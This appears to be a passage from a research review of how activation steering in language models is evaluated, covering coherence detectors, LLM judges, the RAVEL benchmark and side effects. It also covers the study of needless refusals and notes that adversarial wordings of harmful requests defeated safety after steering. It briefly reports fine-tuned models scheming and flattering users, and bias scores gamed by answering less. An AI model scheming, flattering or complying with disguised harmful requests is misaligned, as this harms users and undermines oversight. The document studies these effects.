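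Reporting the whole curve, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* does for side effects, leaves the choice of strength to the reader. It takes more work, because each extra strength requires generating and grading another set of replies. It also doesn't produce a single ranking of methods when their curves cross. All of these rules depend on a grader that can detect broken text, and a minimum quality is meaningless if the grader misses the damage.

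### Success against coherence

Bhalla and colleagues plotted such curves for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their intervention success rate is the share of steered texts that contain the chosen word or phrase, such as "yoga" or "New York". They compared it with an LLM judge's rating of the text's coherence.

The logit lens was also tested as a steering method, alongside SAE features, probes and steering vectors. To steer toward "yoga", for example, this method raises the lens's score for that word, then converts the vocabulary scores back into an activation with an approximate inverse of the lens. The tuned lens works similarly but adds a trained linear correction.

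Success rose with edit size and then levelled off. The two lenses generally succeeded most often at any given edit size, although ReFT-r1 matched them on Gemma. SAE features, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. With the lenses, about 50% to 60% of texts mentioned the topic while coherence stayed close to the unsteered model's. The other steering methods had a considerably worse trade-off between success and coherence. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the steering methods.

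Bhalla and colleagues blame wrong labels for the weak SAE results. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was sometimes about beans, so steering with it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time. The probes perfectly separated texts with and without each topic but still steered poorly, much as the linear probe did on AxBench.

The success measure probably favours the lenses, because it counts appearances of a word and a lens directly raises that word's score. At an excessive strength, steering with the logit lens produced text about a song called "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" by Yoga Yoga Yoga. This counts as a complete success, and only the coherence rating of 3, compared with 7 for the lens's best example, shows that something went wrong. The lens also couldn't steer Gemma or Llama into writing French, because no particular word stands for the French language. On French, religious language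 and gendered language, no steering method was consistently good, and prompting generally still worked best.

### A second voice at another strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a stronger push doesn't always produce more of the same effect, even before the text breaks. Trade-off curves are based on the assumption that it does. Researchers commonly test a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead test a grid of conditions. Its columns are different strengths, and its rows are a single feature, several features at once, and random directions that change the activations by a similar amount.

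Their main example is a Qwen feature that is active when the model says it is an AI without personal thoughts or emotions. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" and collected 12 replies to each of eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", at every steering strength. The unsteered model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its replies. Amplifying the feature lowered the rate to 34.4% at a coefficient of +500 and to zero at +1,000, though it should have kept the rate high if the label described what the feature does. At +500, the model often spoke like a philosopher instead, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

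This is less clear than it sounds, because most of the philosophical replies soon began to repeat their own phrases. By the pair's test, only 12 of the 96 replies were intact at a steering strength of +500, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

The result was cleaner in Gemma, where suppressing a similar feature with a coefficient of −200 made the model speak as "we" in all of its replies to three introspective questions, up from 5.6%. The text remained about as varied as normal. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies, as the feature's label would predict, but the label gives no reason to expect the collective voice. The pair describe this voice as replacing the disclaimer, but since every reply used it, the 61.1% with disclaimers contained both. The example is therefore stronger evidence that the label was incomplete than that one behaviour replaced another.

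A drop in the target behaviour at high strength can also mean that the model has broken down. With another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", replies seemed to lose their philosophical vocabulary at +1,000, but 88.9% of those replies were word loops or nonsense. The two researchers then screened all 50 of their top-ranked Qwen features for switches between behaviours. Their rule flagged one, and its output was also nonsense. They therefore don't estimate how common such switches are, and they note that Qwen was already repeating phrases at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

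### What automatic tests miss

The pair used a standard detector that checks for three signs of broken text: a reply of fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row. It misses repetition of whole phrases. At a coefficient of +500, the disclaimer feature made Qwen write "I ponder on the nature of" repeatedly, and the detector flagged none of the 96 replies.

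The pair therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of distinct words in a text divided by its total number of words. In "I ponder and I ponder", it is 3/5, or 0.6. They divided the average for steered replies by the average for unsteered replies to the same prompts, so 1 means that steered replies are as diverse as unsteered ones on average. They also called a reply intact if it repeated no sequence of five words and had a diversity of at least 0.6. The next table compares these measures with the standard detector.

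| Steering | Coefficient | Diversity relative to unsteered text | Intact replies | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, three features, practical tasks | +500 | 0.35 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, questions about itself | +500 | 0.46 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Gemma, three features, practical tasks | +200 | 0.40 | 0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma, disclaimer feature, introspective questions | −200 | 0.98 | 88.9% | 0% |
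| Llama, top-ranked feature, practical tasks | +10 | 1.09 | 83.3% | 0% |

The detector gives the same clean result for the first row as for the last two, although in the first row diversity had fallen to about a third of normal and no reply was intact. A paper that used this detector to find the usable range of strengths would have included strengths where the text had clearly collapsed.

Diversity alone can miss broken text, because nonsense can be varied. Replies steered with one set of three other Qwen features had a diversity of 1.17, higher than the unsteered text, but the detector flagged 54.2% of them. Longer texts also tend to repeat more words, so diversity works best for comparing replies of similar length. Detecting broken text therefore requires both measures. The two researchers haven't checked either measure against human ratings, and they chose the cut-off for an intact reply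 by inspecting examples.

Perplexity is a common alternative. It measures how predictable a text of T tokens is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ))

where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after reading all the earlier ones. Word salad is unpredictable and gets a high perplexity. A loop is easy to predict once it has started. If the model gives each token of a loop a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1, while ordinary text with a typical probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. A rule that treats low perplexity as good would prefer the loop.

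Some researchers do this calculation with the unsteered version of the model that wrote the text. This adds a problem, because successful steering should produce text to which the unsteered model assigns low probability. Before screening the 50 Qwen features, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen decided to accept a text only if its average negative log-likelihood per token was less than twice the normal value. They conclude that the measure "runs backwards", because the rule accepted strings such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", at about 1.3 times normal, and rejected the philosophical voice, at 6.8 times normal.

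That conclusion is partly right. The measure clearly missed looping text, but most of the philosophical replies it rejected also repeated phrases, so they are weak evidence that it rejects good text. It also gave a high value, 4.4 times normal, to some broken recipes that the repetition detector mostly missed. The measure detects surprising text, but it does not distinguish surprise caused by the new behaviour from surprise caused by damage.

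Multiple-choice scoring avoids all these problems because it doesn't use free text, but this also means it can't detect broken text. The model only has to rank one letter or answer above another, and it might still do so when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph.

### Three features together, and random directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered Qwen with three features at once: the disclaimer feature, one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder about the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them with a coefficient of −500 left practical tasks intact. When they suppressed all three, the model wrote a tomato soup recipe that kept the usual layout but was filled with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Its instructions for changing a tyre contained similar codes, and its explanation of a car engine repeated the phrase "high-pressure".

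The pair interpret this to mean that the features can stand in for one another, so that the model fails only when it loses all three. A simpler explanation is that three vectors make a larger push. The length of the sum of three vectors of length 1 depends on the cosine similarities between them:

√(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

At a coefficient of −500, the combined push is about 955, almost twice the push from a single feature. Comparing the two at the same coefficient therefore mixes the effect of using more features with the effect of making a larger change.

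The pair tested this explanation by steering the model in 50 random directions with a coefficient of −1,000. This changed the activations by about as much as joint suppression did. The norms grew by a factor of 1.58 for the random directions and 1.50 for the joint set, and the steered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the originals in both cases. The invented codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies under joint suppression and 6 of 2,400 under random steering. For the recipe alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. Steering with five other sets of three features, with combined pushes of almost the same size, produced no codes in 360 replies.

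These controls are good evidence that the codes depend on the particular steering direction, but random directions also damaged the text. On Qwen, the standard detector flagged 8.5% of the randomly steered replies and 4.2% of those under joint suppression, and lexical diversity fell to 0.65 and 0.56 of normal, respectively. The five other feature sets damaged the text too, with the detector flagging between 8.3% and 54.2% of replies. The test for codes matches patterns such as "Vc. 100+", so the pair evidently wrote it with the joint replies in mind.

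On the other models, the gap also appeared in general damage. Amplifying three Gemma features broke 58.3% of practical replies, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size, although suppressing the features did no more damage than random steering. When three Llama features were suppressed, the detector flagged 20.8% of practical replies and diversity fell to 0.30. With random directions of the same size, it flagged none and diversity was 0.90. But pushing just one of the Llama features equally far led to 12.5% of replies being flagged and a diversity of 0.27, so most of the apparent effect of combining features on Llama came from the larger push.

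A random-direction control is worth adding to any steering benchmark because it shows how much of an effect comes from merely disturbing the model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* creates its control by shuffling the labels on the training examples before computing DiffMean, so the direction still comes from real activations but no longer represents the concept. A direction drawn at random from the whole activation space is probably an easier control to beat, because it may lie mostly along directions the model rarely uses.

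The study covers only models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and uses the same six prompts for most of its experiments, half introspective and half practical. Two of its three SAEs were trained on base models but used to steer the chat versions. The Llama model was damaged even though its SAE does match, which suggests that this mismatch is not the whole explanation. But the percentages could change a good deal with other prompts, and larger models might tolerate steering better.

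### How well do LLM judges agree with people?

None of the automatic tests can measure whether a reply answers the question, so most benchmarks use an LLM judge. How well its grades match human grades depends mainly on what it is grading.

Judges are most reliable on simple questions about content. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 94% of labels for the presence of the target concept. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers diffusion language models, reports agreement of 99% on sentiment and 97% on topic, but only 73% on fluency, and 55% for texts with a middling fluency score. These figures may be too high, because the two annotators were authors who marked whether they agreed with the judge's grade instead of giving their own.

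Weak agreement on middling fluency matters for AxBench because a zero for fluency makes the whole score zero. Two judges with slightly different standards for broken text could therefore give the same replies very different average scores.

People also disagree about some qualities. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered Qwen 3.5 9B to write requests more like a human user's, and had 30 people rate 200 of them. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human average overall, but only 0.44 for informality. The raters also agreed with each other much less about informality than about brevity, so the low correlation may be due more to a vague criterion than to a bad judge.

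Judges may also exaggerate the effect of steering. In the same experiment, the average human rating rose by 1.54, from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at the highest strength, while the judge's average rose by 1.76, from 1.63 to 3.39. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4o about which methods were better but saw smaller differences between them. The raters had written the paper, however, and may have had expectations about the results.

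Changing the judge may also change the results. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. If two raters agree on 75% of items and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Kappa was 0.51 between the paper's judge and people, but only 0.39 between different judges. Comparing scores from papers that use different judges is therefore risky, even if each paper has checked its own judge.

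Many of these checks are small. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini's ratings of 50 steered texts with those of one postgraduate student and found a correlation of about 0.70. It also warns that steering papers often use the same model to generate texts and to grade them. A check of overall agreement might not reveal whether that model favours its own style.

Bhalla and colleagues had people rate 100 texts from each of four models without knowing which method had produced them. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's was 0.94 for Llama-3-8B, 0.80 for both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and 0.71 for GPT-2. The paper lists r² values that do not match these correlations. For example, it gives 0.75 for Llama-3-8B, although 0.94 squared is 0.88. The judge's ratings agree with human ratings in either case, but how closely is unclear.

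In the most relevant check for AxBench, Xenos and colleagues had 23 people grade 296 replies on the benchmark's three criteria, using the same scale as the judge. The people and the judge ranked all five conditions, including the unsteered model, in the same order. Both gave CCS an average of 1.01, while the next best method averaged 0.50 from one and 0.66 from the other. The judge was stricter about fluency, but this didn't change the ranking. These results show that a judge can recognise a large difference between methods, but about 60 replies per condition are too few to show whether it would get a much smaller one right, such as HyperSteer's lead of 0.016 over prompting on Gemma-2-9B.

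## What does it mean for an intervention to be precise?

An intervention is precise if it changes its target and nothing else except what that change requires. For example, a model steered to talk about a bridge must also use different words and leave out something it would otherwise have written. To test precision, a researcher has to list what must stay the same and decide which other changes follow from the target. Benchmarks differ in these choices, so a method can be precise on one benchmark but not on another.

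### Intended consequences and side effects

Suppose an intervention makes a model treat Paris as a city in Japan. The model should then answer "yen" when asked which currency people use in Paris. A test with "euro" as the correct answer would penalise the model for being consistent. But the model should still say that the city's name has five letters.

Other cases depend on what "in Japan" means. If Japan has annexed Paris, the currency changes but the latitude doesn't. If the city has moved to Japan, both change. The edit doesn't specify which is meant, so the benchmark's designers have to decide.

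When editing one fact in a model implies changes to other facts, researchers call those changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often failed to make these changes. A test that only checked whether unrelated facts stayed the same would have missed these failures and given the best score to an edit that changed as little as possible.

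A side effect is a change that doesn't follow from the intervention's target, so whether a change counts as one depends on how the researcher describes the target. For example, answering dangerous requests more often is an intended consequence if the target is "refuse less often", but a side effect if the target is "refuse fewer harmless requests".

### RAVEL: change one attribute, keep the rest

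*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how precisely interpretability methods can intervene on a model's factual knowledge. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Every entity has several attributes. Each of the 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. An interpretability method has to find the part of the model's activations that represents one attribute and none of the others.

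One test of precision swaps a feature's value between two entities. To test a continent feature, the researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of", overwrite the feature with Tokyo's value, and see whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". They make the same swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". Because the new value comes from a real input, the researchers don't have to choose a steering strength, and the feature only takes values that the model produces by itself.

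The score has two parts. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer becomes the second entity's. Isolation is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

In an invented example, a method swaps the country feature, and the model gives the new country on 80% of prompts, which is the cause score. The language stays the same on 60% of prompts, the continent on 70%, the time zone on 80%, and latitude and longitude on 95% each. The isolation score is the average of these five rates, 80%. The final score is the average of cause and isolation, also 80%. A method that changed the country on only 60% of prompts but always left the other attributes unchanged would get the same final score.

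This rule counts every change in another attribute as an error, even if it follows from the change to the target. A model that places Paris in Japan but still in Europe gets a full score. If the researchers instead expected all of the city's attributes to match its new location, the other five answers should change too. In the example, they changed on only 20% of prompts on average, so the final score would be at most 50%.

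RAVEL's rule is reasonable for testing whether a model stores two facts separately. If it does, a swap can change one without changing the other, even if the result is odd. The rule would be poor for a tool that updates facts, because its users want the model's answers to agree with each other.

The benchmark also needs facts that the model gets right without any intervention. Suppose the model places Tokyo in China. A perfect swap of the country feature would then make it place Paris in China, and the test would count that as a failure. If the model couldn't reliably name the language spoken in Paris, a wrong answer after the swap might have nothing to do with the swap. Huang and colleagues therefore mostly use facts that the model already gets right. This makes errors easier to interpret, but it limits the scores to those facts.

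### What RAVEL found

Huang and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing what to swap in Llama 2 7B. All eight changed the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, and each method's score comes from its best layer. The table gives disentanglement scores in percent, for entities and for prompts held out from training.

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
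| Full swap | The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Main directions of variation that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | SAE features that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | Directions that a classifier needs to read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Individual numbers in the activation, chosen by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | As DBM, but training also rewards keeping other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
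| DAS | Directions trained on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | As DAS, but training also rewards keeping other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are worse than they may look. If the model knows every fact, an intervention that does nothing has a cause of about 0% and an isolation of 100%, so it scores about 50%. A full swap that works perfectly has a cause of 100% and an isolation of about 0%, so it also scores about 50%. The SAE scored higher than the actual full swap but did not reach 50%. This may be partly because swapping SAE features replaces the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which can change answers by itself.

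The leading method, multi-task DAS, had an advantage because its training closely matched the test. It learned from examples of what should change and what should stay the same, while the SAE learned only to reconstruct activations. The result shows that there are directions that isolate many of these attributes, but a researcher may need to know which attribute to isolate before finding its direction.

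A method's score depends partly on which attributes are supposed to stay fixed. Swapping the continent feature found by plain DAS also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Multi-task DAS largely prevented such changes and scored higher as a result, even though a city on a different continent would usually have a different time zone.

Even multi-task DAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The five methods that trained on labelled attributes or swaps all had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than any one method. A link between country and language makes sense, but a city's latitude does not determine its longitude, so a change in one when the researcher swaps the other is clearly a side effect.

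*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers a similar explanation for behaviours. If a model represents several kinds of behaviour in the same small region of activation space, steering one will also affect the others. A better choice of vector may then reduce side effects without removing them.

### Three kinds of precision

Facts have right answers, but no table lists how a model should respond to every request after someone makes it less cautious. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore test precision by choosing particular behaviours that should stay the same. They call precision "specificity" and divide it into three kinds:

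- **General:** the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
- **Control:** the model keeps behaviour closely related to the target.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps that related behaviour when the inputs change, for example when someone words a request to mislead it.

For each kind, they measure

Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

where m is a score for which higher is better. A negative Δ means that steering did damage.

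A review of twelve earlier methods and benchmarks found that most tested only general abilities, and some did not test even those. Some, including AxBench, checked only whether the text stayed coherent. Two tested related behaviour, one of them only partly, and none tested whether their results held when the inputs changed.

In their main experiment, Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce needless refusals. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but they also refuse some harmless ones, such as one for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to answer more of these harmless requests, using five methods: DiffMean, a linear probe, a supervised steering vector, ReFT-r1 and partial orthogonalisation, which removes a "needless refusal" direction after adjusting it to avoid the direction for justified refusals.

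They measured general abilities with MMLU, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), and perplexity. For control and robustness, another model, Llama Guard 2, graded the safety of replies to harmful requests. The robustness test combined each of 100 harmful requests with 25 adversarial wordings, for 2,500 prompts. The next table shows the results for DiffMean before and after steering.

| Model | Answers to harmless requests | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial wording |
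|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering Llama-3.1-8B lowered safety by 0.04 on plain harmful requests and by 0.28 on adversarially worded ones. Testing only the plain requests would have made steering look nearly harmless.

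The other methods had the same problem. Across all 20 combinations of method and model, the change in safety on plain requests ranged from −0.10 to +0.05 and averaged −0.01. With adversarial wording, safety fell in every combination, by 0.05 to 0.30 and by 0.16 on average. The average gain in answers to harmless requests was 0.14.

The way Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength probably explains some of this gap. For each method with an adjustable strength, they picked the value that best separated answers to harmless requests from answers to plainly worded harmful ones. This rule protects safety on plainly worded requests but not on adversarially worded ones.

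Subtracting scores can also exaggerate the difference between the two tests. If we read the safety scores as shares of safe replies, the odds of a safe reply from Llama-3.1-8B fell by a factor of 2.4 on plain requests and 3.3 on adversarial ones. These factors are much closer together than the drops in score, 0.04 and 0.28. The unsteered model was already close to complying with many adversarial requests, so even a small effect from steering could make it comply. This can't fully explain the difference, because Gemma became safer on plain requests and less safe on adversarial ones. For anyone deploying the model, the number of additional unsafe replies matters more than the odds.

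When Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations, harmful requests with adversarial wording lay close to harmless requests. They suggest this is why a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. The plot shows only the two main directions of variation, so it is suggestive but does not establish the cause.

Including examples of the behavior to preserve in the training data did not solve the problem. In the runs above, the first four methods were trained on data that included harmful requests paired with refusals. DiffMean on Llama-3.1-8B did about as well without those examples, with safety falling by 0.03 on plain requests and 0.28 on adversarial ones.

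The interventions mostly left general abilities intact. The clearest exception was the supervised steering vector on Qwen, which lowered the MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33. Goyal and Daumé report no other significant losses in this experiment, but a loss of a few points can easily go undetected with only 500 questions. DiffMean's 0.07 drop on MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B might therefore be real.

### The same pattern without an attacker

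Goyal and Daumé also steered the models to answer from a supplied text rather than from what they learned in training. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 American college basketball championship. The true answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but the supplied text names the Duke Blue Devils, so the steered model should answer Duke.

With DiffMean on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on such questions rose from 0.35 to 0.52. Without any text, the model still answered from memory about as well as before, at 0.48 compared with 0.49. But when the text was related to the question without answering it, such as a sentence about the 1996 champions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.25. Accuracy with this kind of text fell for all five methods on all four models.

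Whether this is a side effect again depends on the target. A model that gives more weight to supplied text will also give more weight to misleading text. That is expected if the target is "trust the text", but it is a failure if the target is "use the text when it answers the question", which is what most users would want. A steering vector trained only on examples where the text holds the answer is unlikely to capture this distinction.

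### How a combined score can hide imprecision

Side effects can also improve a score. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The overall bias score did not show this difference. They use "fidelity" to mean the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended.

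The scoring rule of *StereoSet* (2020), a well-known test of stereotypes, shows how such a score can mislead. A model chooses between a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical one and a meaningless one. Let L be the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, and S the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The combined score is

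score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

An ideal model has an L of 100 and an S of 50, which gives a score of 100. Suppose a model starts with an L of 80 and an S of 60, for a score of 64. If steering makes meaningless options less likely, so that L rises to 95 while S stays at 60, the score rises to 76. The model then appears less biased even though it prefers the stereotype as often as before.

Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more, but the effect may not be general. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four instruction-tuned models, and L on *StereoSet* changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

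Li and colleagues found a different problem on BBQ, another test of social bias. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text does not contain the answer and the right choice is "unknown". The score for these questions is

score = a × (2q − 1)

where a is the share of questions on which the model picks a person or group instead of "unknown", and q is the share of those choices that fit the stereotype. A score closer to zero counts as less biased, so a model can improve simply by answering less often.

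Their results for questions about religion show the effect. Steering Qwen2.5-7B improved the score slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing each score by the share answered shows that the model became more likely to choose the stereotype when it did answer, with q rising from about 54% to 57%.

The ambiguous score fell in all eleven categories, by 0.143 on average. On questions where the text gives the answer, BBQ's bias score leaves out "unknown" replies. That score fell in only eight categories, and its average fall over all eleven was 0.020. In a check of 1,500 of these questions from six categories, steering switched 20.8% of the replies to "unknown", even though the text gave the answer.

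Li and colleagues describe this set-up as a stress test. Answering less often explained more than half of the score change in only 17% of the 99 configurations, and the median share it explained was 4%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ambiguous score did not improve, but the model's preference for stereotypes fell in all six categories tested. An improved bias score can therefore be genuine, but readers can't tell unless the paper also reports how often the model answered.

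A list of checks will also miss side effects that nobody thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model's outputs before and after an intervention to find differences in behaviour, then tests which ones are statistically reliable. The search has to correct for the number of tests, because with a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, about ten of 200 unchanged behaviours will appear to have changed. The method does this by controlling the share of false alarms among the differences it reports.

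### Should prompting and fine-tuning meet the same standard?

Other ways of changing a model's behaviour are imprecise too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) had language models rewrite texts to be harder to read. The instructions did not mention formality, but the models also made the texts more formal. Newer and larger models were not meaningfully better at producing the requested combination of qualities.

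Li and colleagues compared a one-line prompt with steering on BBQ's questions about age. The prompt lowered the rate of stereotypical answers by 0.113, of which 0.067 came from the model answering less often and 0.046 from a change in its preference. Steering lowered the rate by 0.079, but only because the model answered less often. Its preference shifted toward stereotypical answers by 0.029. Prompting was more precise here, but more than half of its apparent benefit also came from the model answering less often.

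Fine-tuning can have much broader side effects. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) reports that when Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in 2025, the models also began to scheme, flatter users and misbehave in other ways unrelated to code.

When the aim is to control a model, steering, prompting and fine-tuning should face the same tests, because users are affected by what the model does, whichever technique caused it. If a steering vector makes a model slightly more formal as a side effect, that counts against it only if a prompt or fine-tuning with the same target effect would have had smaller side effects. Goyal and Daumé compare steered models only with unsteered ones, so their results do not show whether a prompt against needless refusals would have weakened safety as much. *SteeringControl* (2025) tests different steering methods on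 a common set of secondary behaviours, and researchers could run the same tests on prompts and fine-tuned models.

Side effects are easier to correct with some techniques than with others. If a prompt produces text that is too formal, the user can ask for an informal version, while correcting a steering vector takes new training examples or another vector. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its side effects remain in every conversation until someone retrains or replaces the model. That is a good reason to test a fine-tuned model more widely before release.

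Steering should be held to a stricter standard than prompting when the aim is to explain a model. A researcher who labels a feature "country" is claiming that the model stores a city's country there, whereas prompting a model to mention Japan involves no such claim. If changing the feature also changes the longitude the model gives for the city, the label is at best incomplete, even if a prompt would have had the same side effect.

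## How common are side effects, and can they be predicted?

Steering one behaviour usually changes others, often in ways nobody would guess from the vector's label. Researchers can partly predict whether another behaviour will increase or decrease, but they still fail to predict most of the largest effects.

### Anthropic's 29 features

In October 2024, Anthropic tested steering with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. It measured the steered model's bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice opinion questions about abortion and immigration. It measured ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

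Anthropic varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Steering had relatively little effect on ability between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The usable range was much the same for all 29 features. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which the model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". With the feature for awareness of gender bias at 5, the model completed the sentence using "she" and added a note about pronouns. At 12, it greeted the user and wrote about women in primary school teaching.

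Within the usable range, many features did what their labels suggested, but they also had unexpected effects. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed the share of those answers by only 3.9 points. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%.

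Anthropic suspects that the model represents some of these concepts in related ways, and its comparison with prompting fits that explanation. Across five prompts with different views on abortion, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83.0% (70 points), and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.5% (35 points). The off-target change was 50% as large as the intended one, compared with 43% for the anti-abortion feature. But the pattern was irregular, since the prompt that most strongly supported abortion rights produced 40.9% anti-immigration answers and a milder version produced only 16.3%.

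Two of the 29 features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, looked promising because they tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature also slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ, as it would if the model answered "unknown" more often. Li and colleagues found that problem in their own BBQ results, but Anthropic's charts show only bias and accuracy, so readers can't check whether "unknown" answers increased.

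The study shows that side effects happen, but not how common they are. Anthropic looked at 29 features out of millions, chosen for their subject, and used only multiple-choice tests. It also estimated the model's answers from ten samples per question, which made small effects hard to detect.

### What steering can cost in accuracy

Anthropic found a usable range of steering strengths, which suggests that moderate steering does little harm to a model's abilities. But *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports large losses in ability with a commercial tool at its default strength.

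The interpretability company Goodfire made the tool, Auto Steer. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it. It then finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets and chooses a value for each feature. Sprejer and colleagues used it to request 14 styles, such as "concise" or "humorous", from two Llama models. The models had to reason step by step through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. GPT-4o mini rated the replies out of 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

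| Condition | 8B: accuracy | 8B: coherence | 8B: behaviour | 70B: accuracy | 70B: coherence | 70B: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than a prompt did, but it reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The losses varied widely between styles. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when steered to be concise but 24.7% when steered to be educational, about what it would get by guessing among four options.

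Steering may have reduced knowledge by less than this loss suggests, because replies without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues also tested only the default steering strength, and they acknowledge that weaker steering might preserve accuracy. The larger model could have lost less accuracy because the default strength steered it less strongly.

Steering a single feature can also make a model less capable. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to a value of 10. Refusals of unsafe requests on one test rose from 58% to 91%, but refusals of safe requests rose from 6% to 41%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.8% to 58.6%. Clamping the feature to 12 lowered MMLU accuracy to 36.0%. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals cannot explain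 the drop. Instead, it started picking option C far more often than the others. Steering a philosophy feature caused similar damage, which suggests the problem was not specific to refusal.

Steering does not always cause such losses. *YaPO* (2026), which steers models towards the norms of particular cultures, reports MMLU scores close to the unsteered model's for every steering method tested. Goyal and Daumé also found that steering left general abilities mostly intact.

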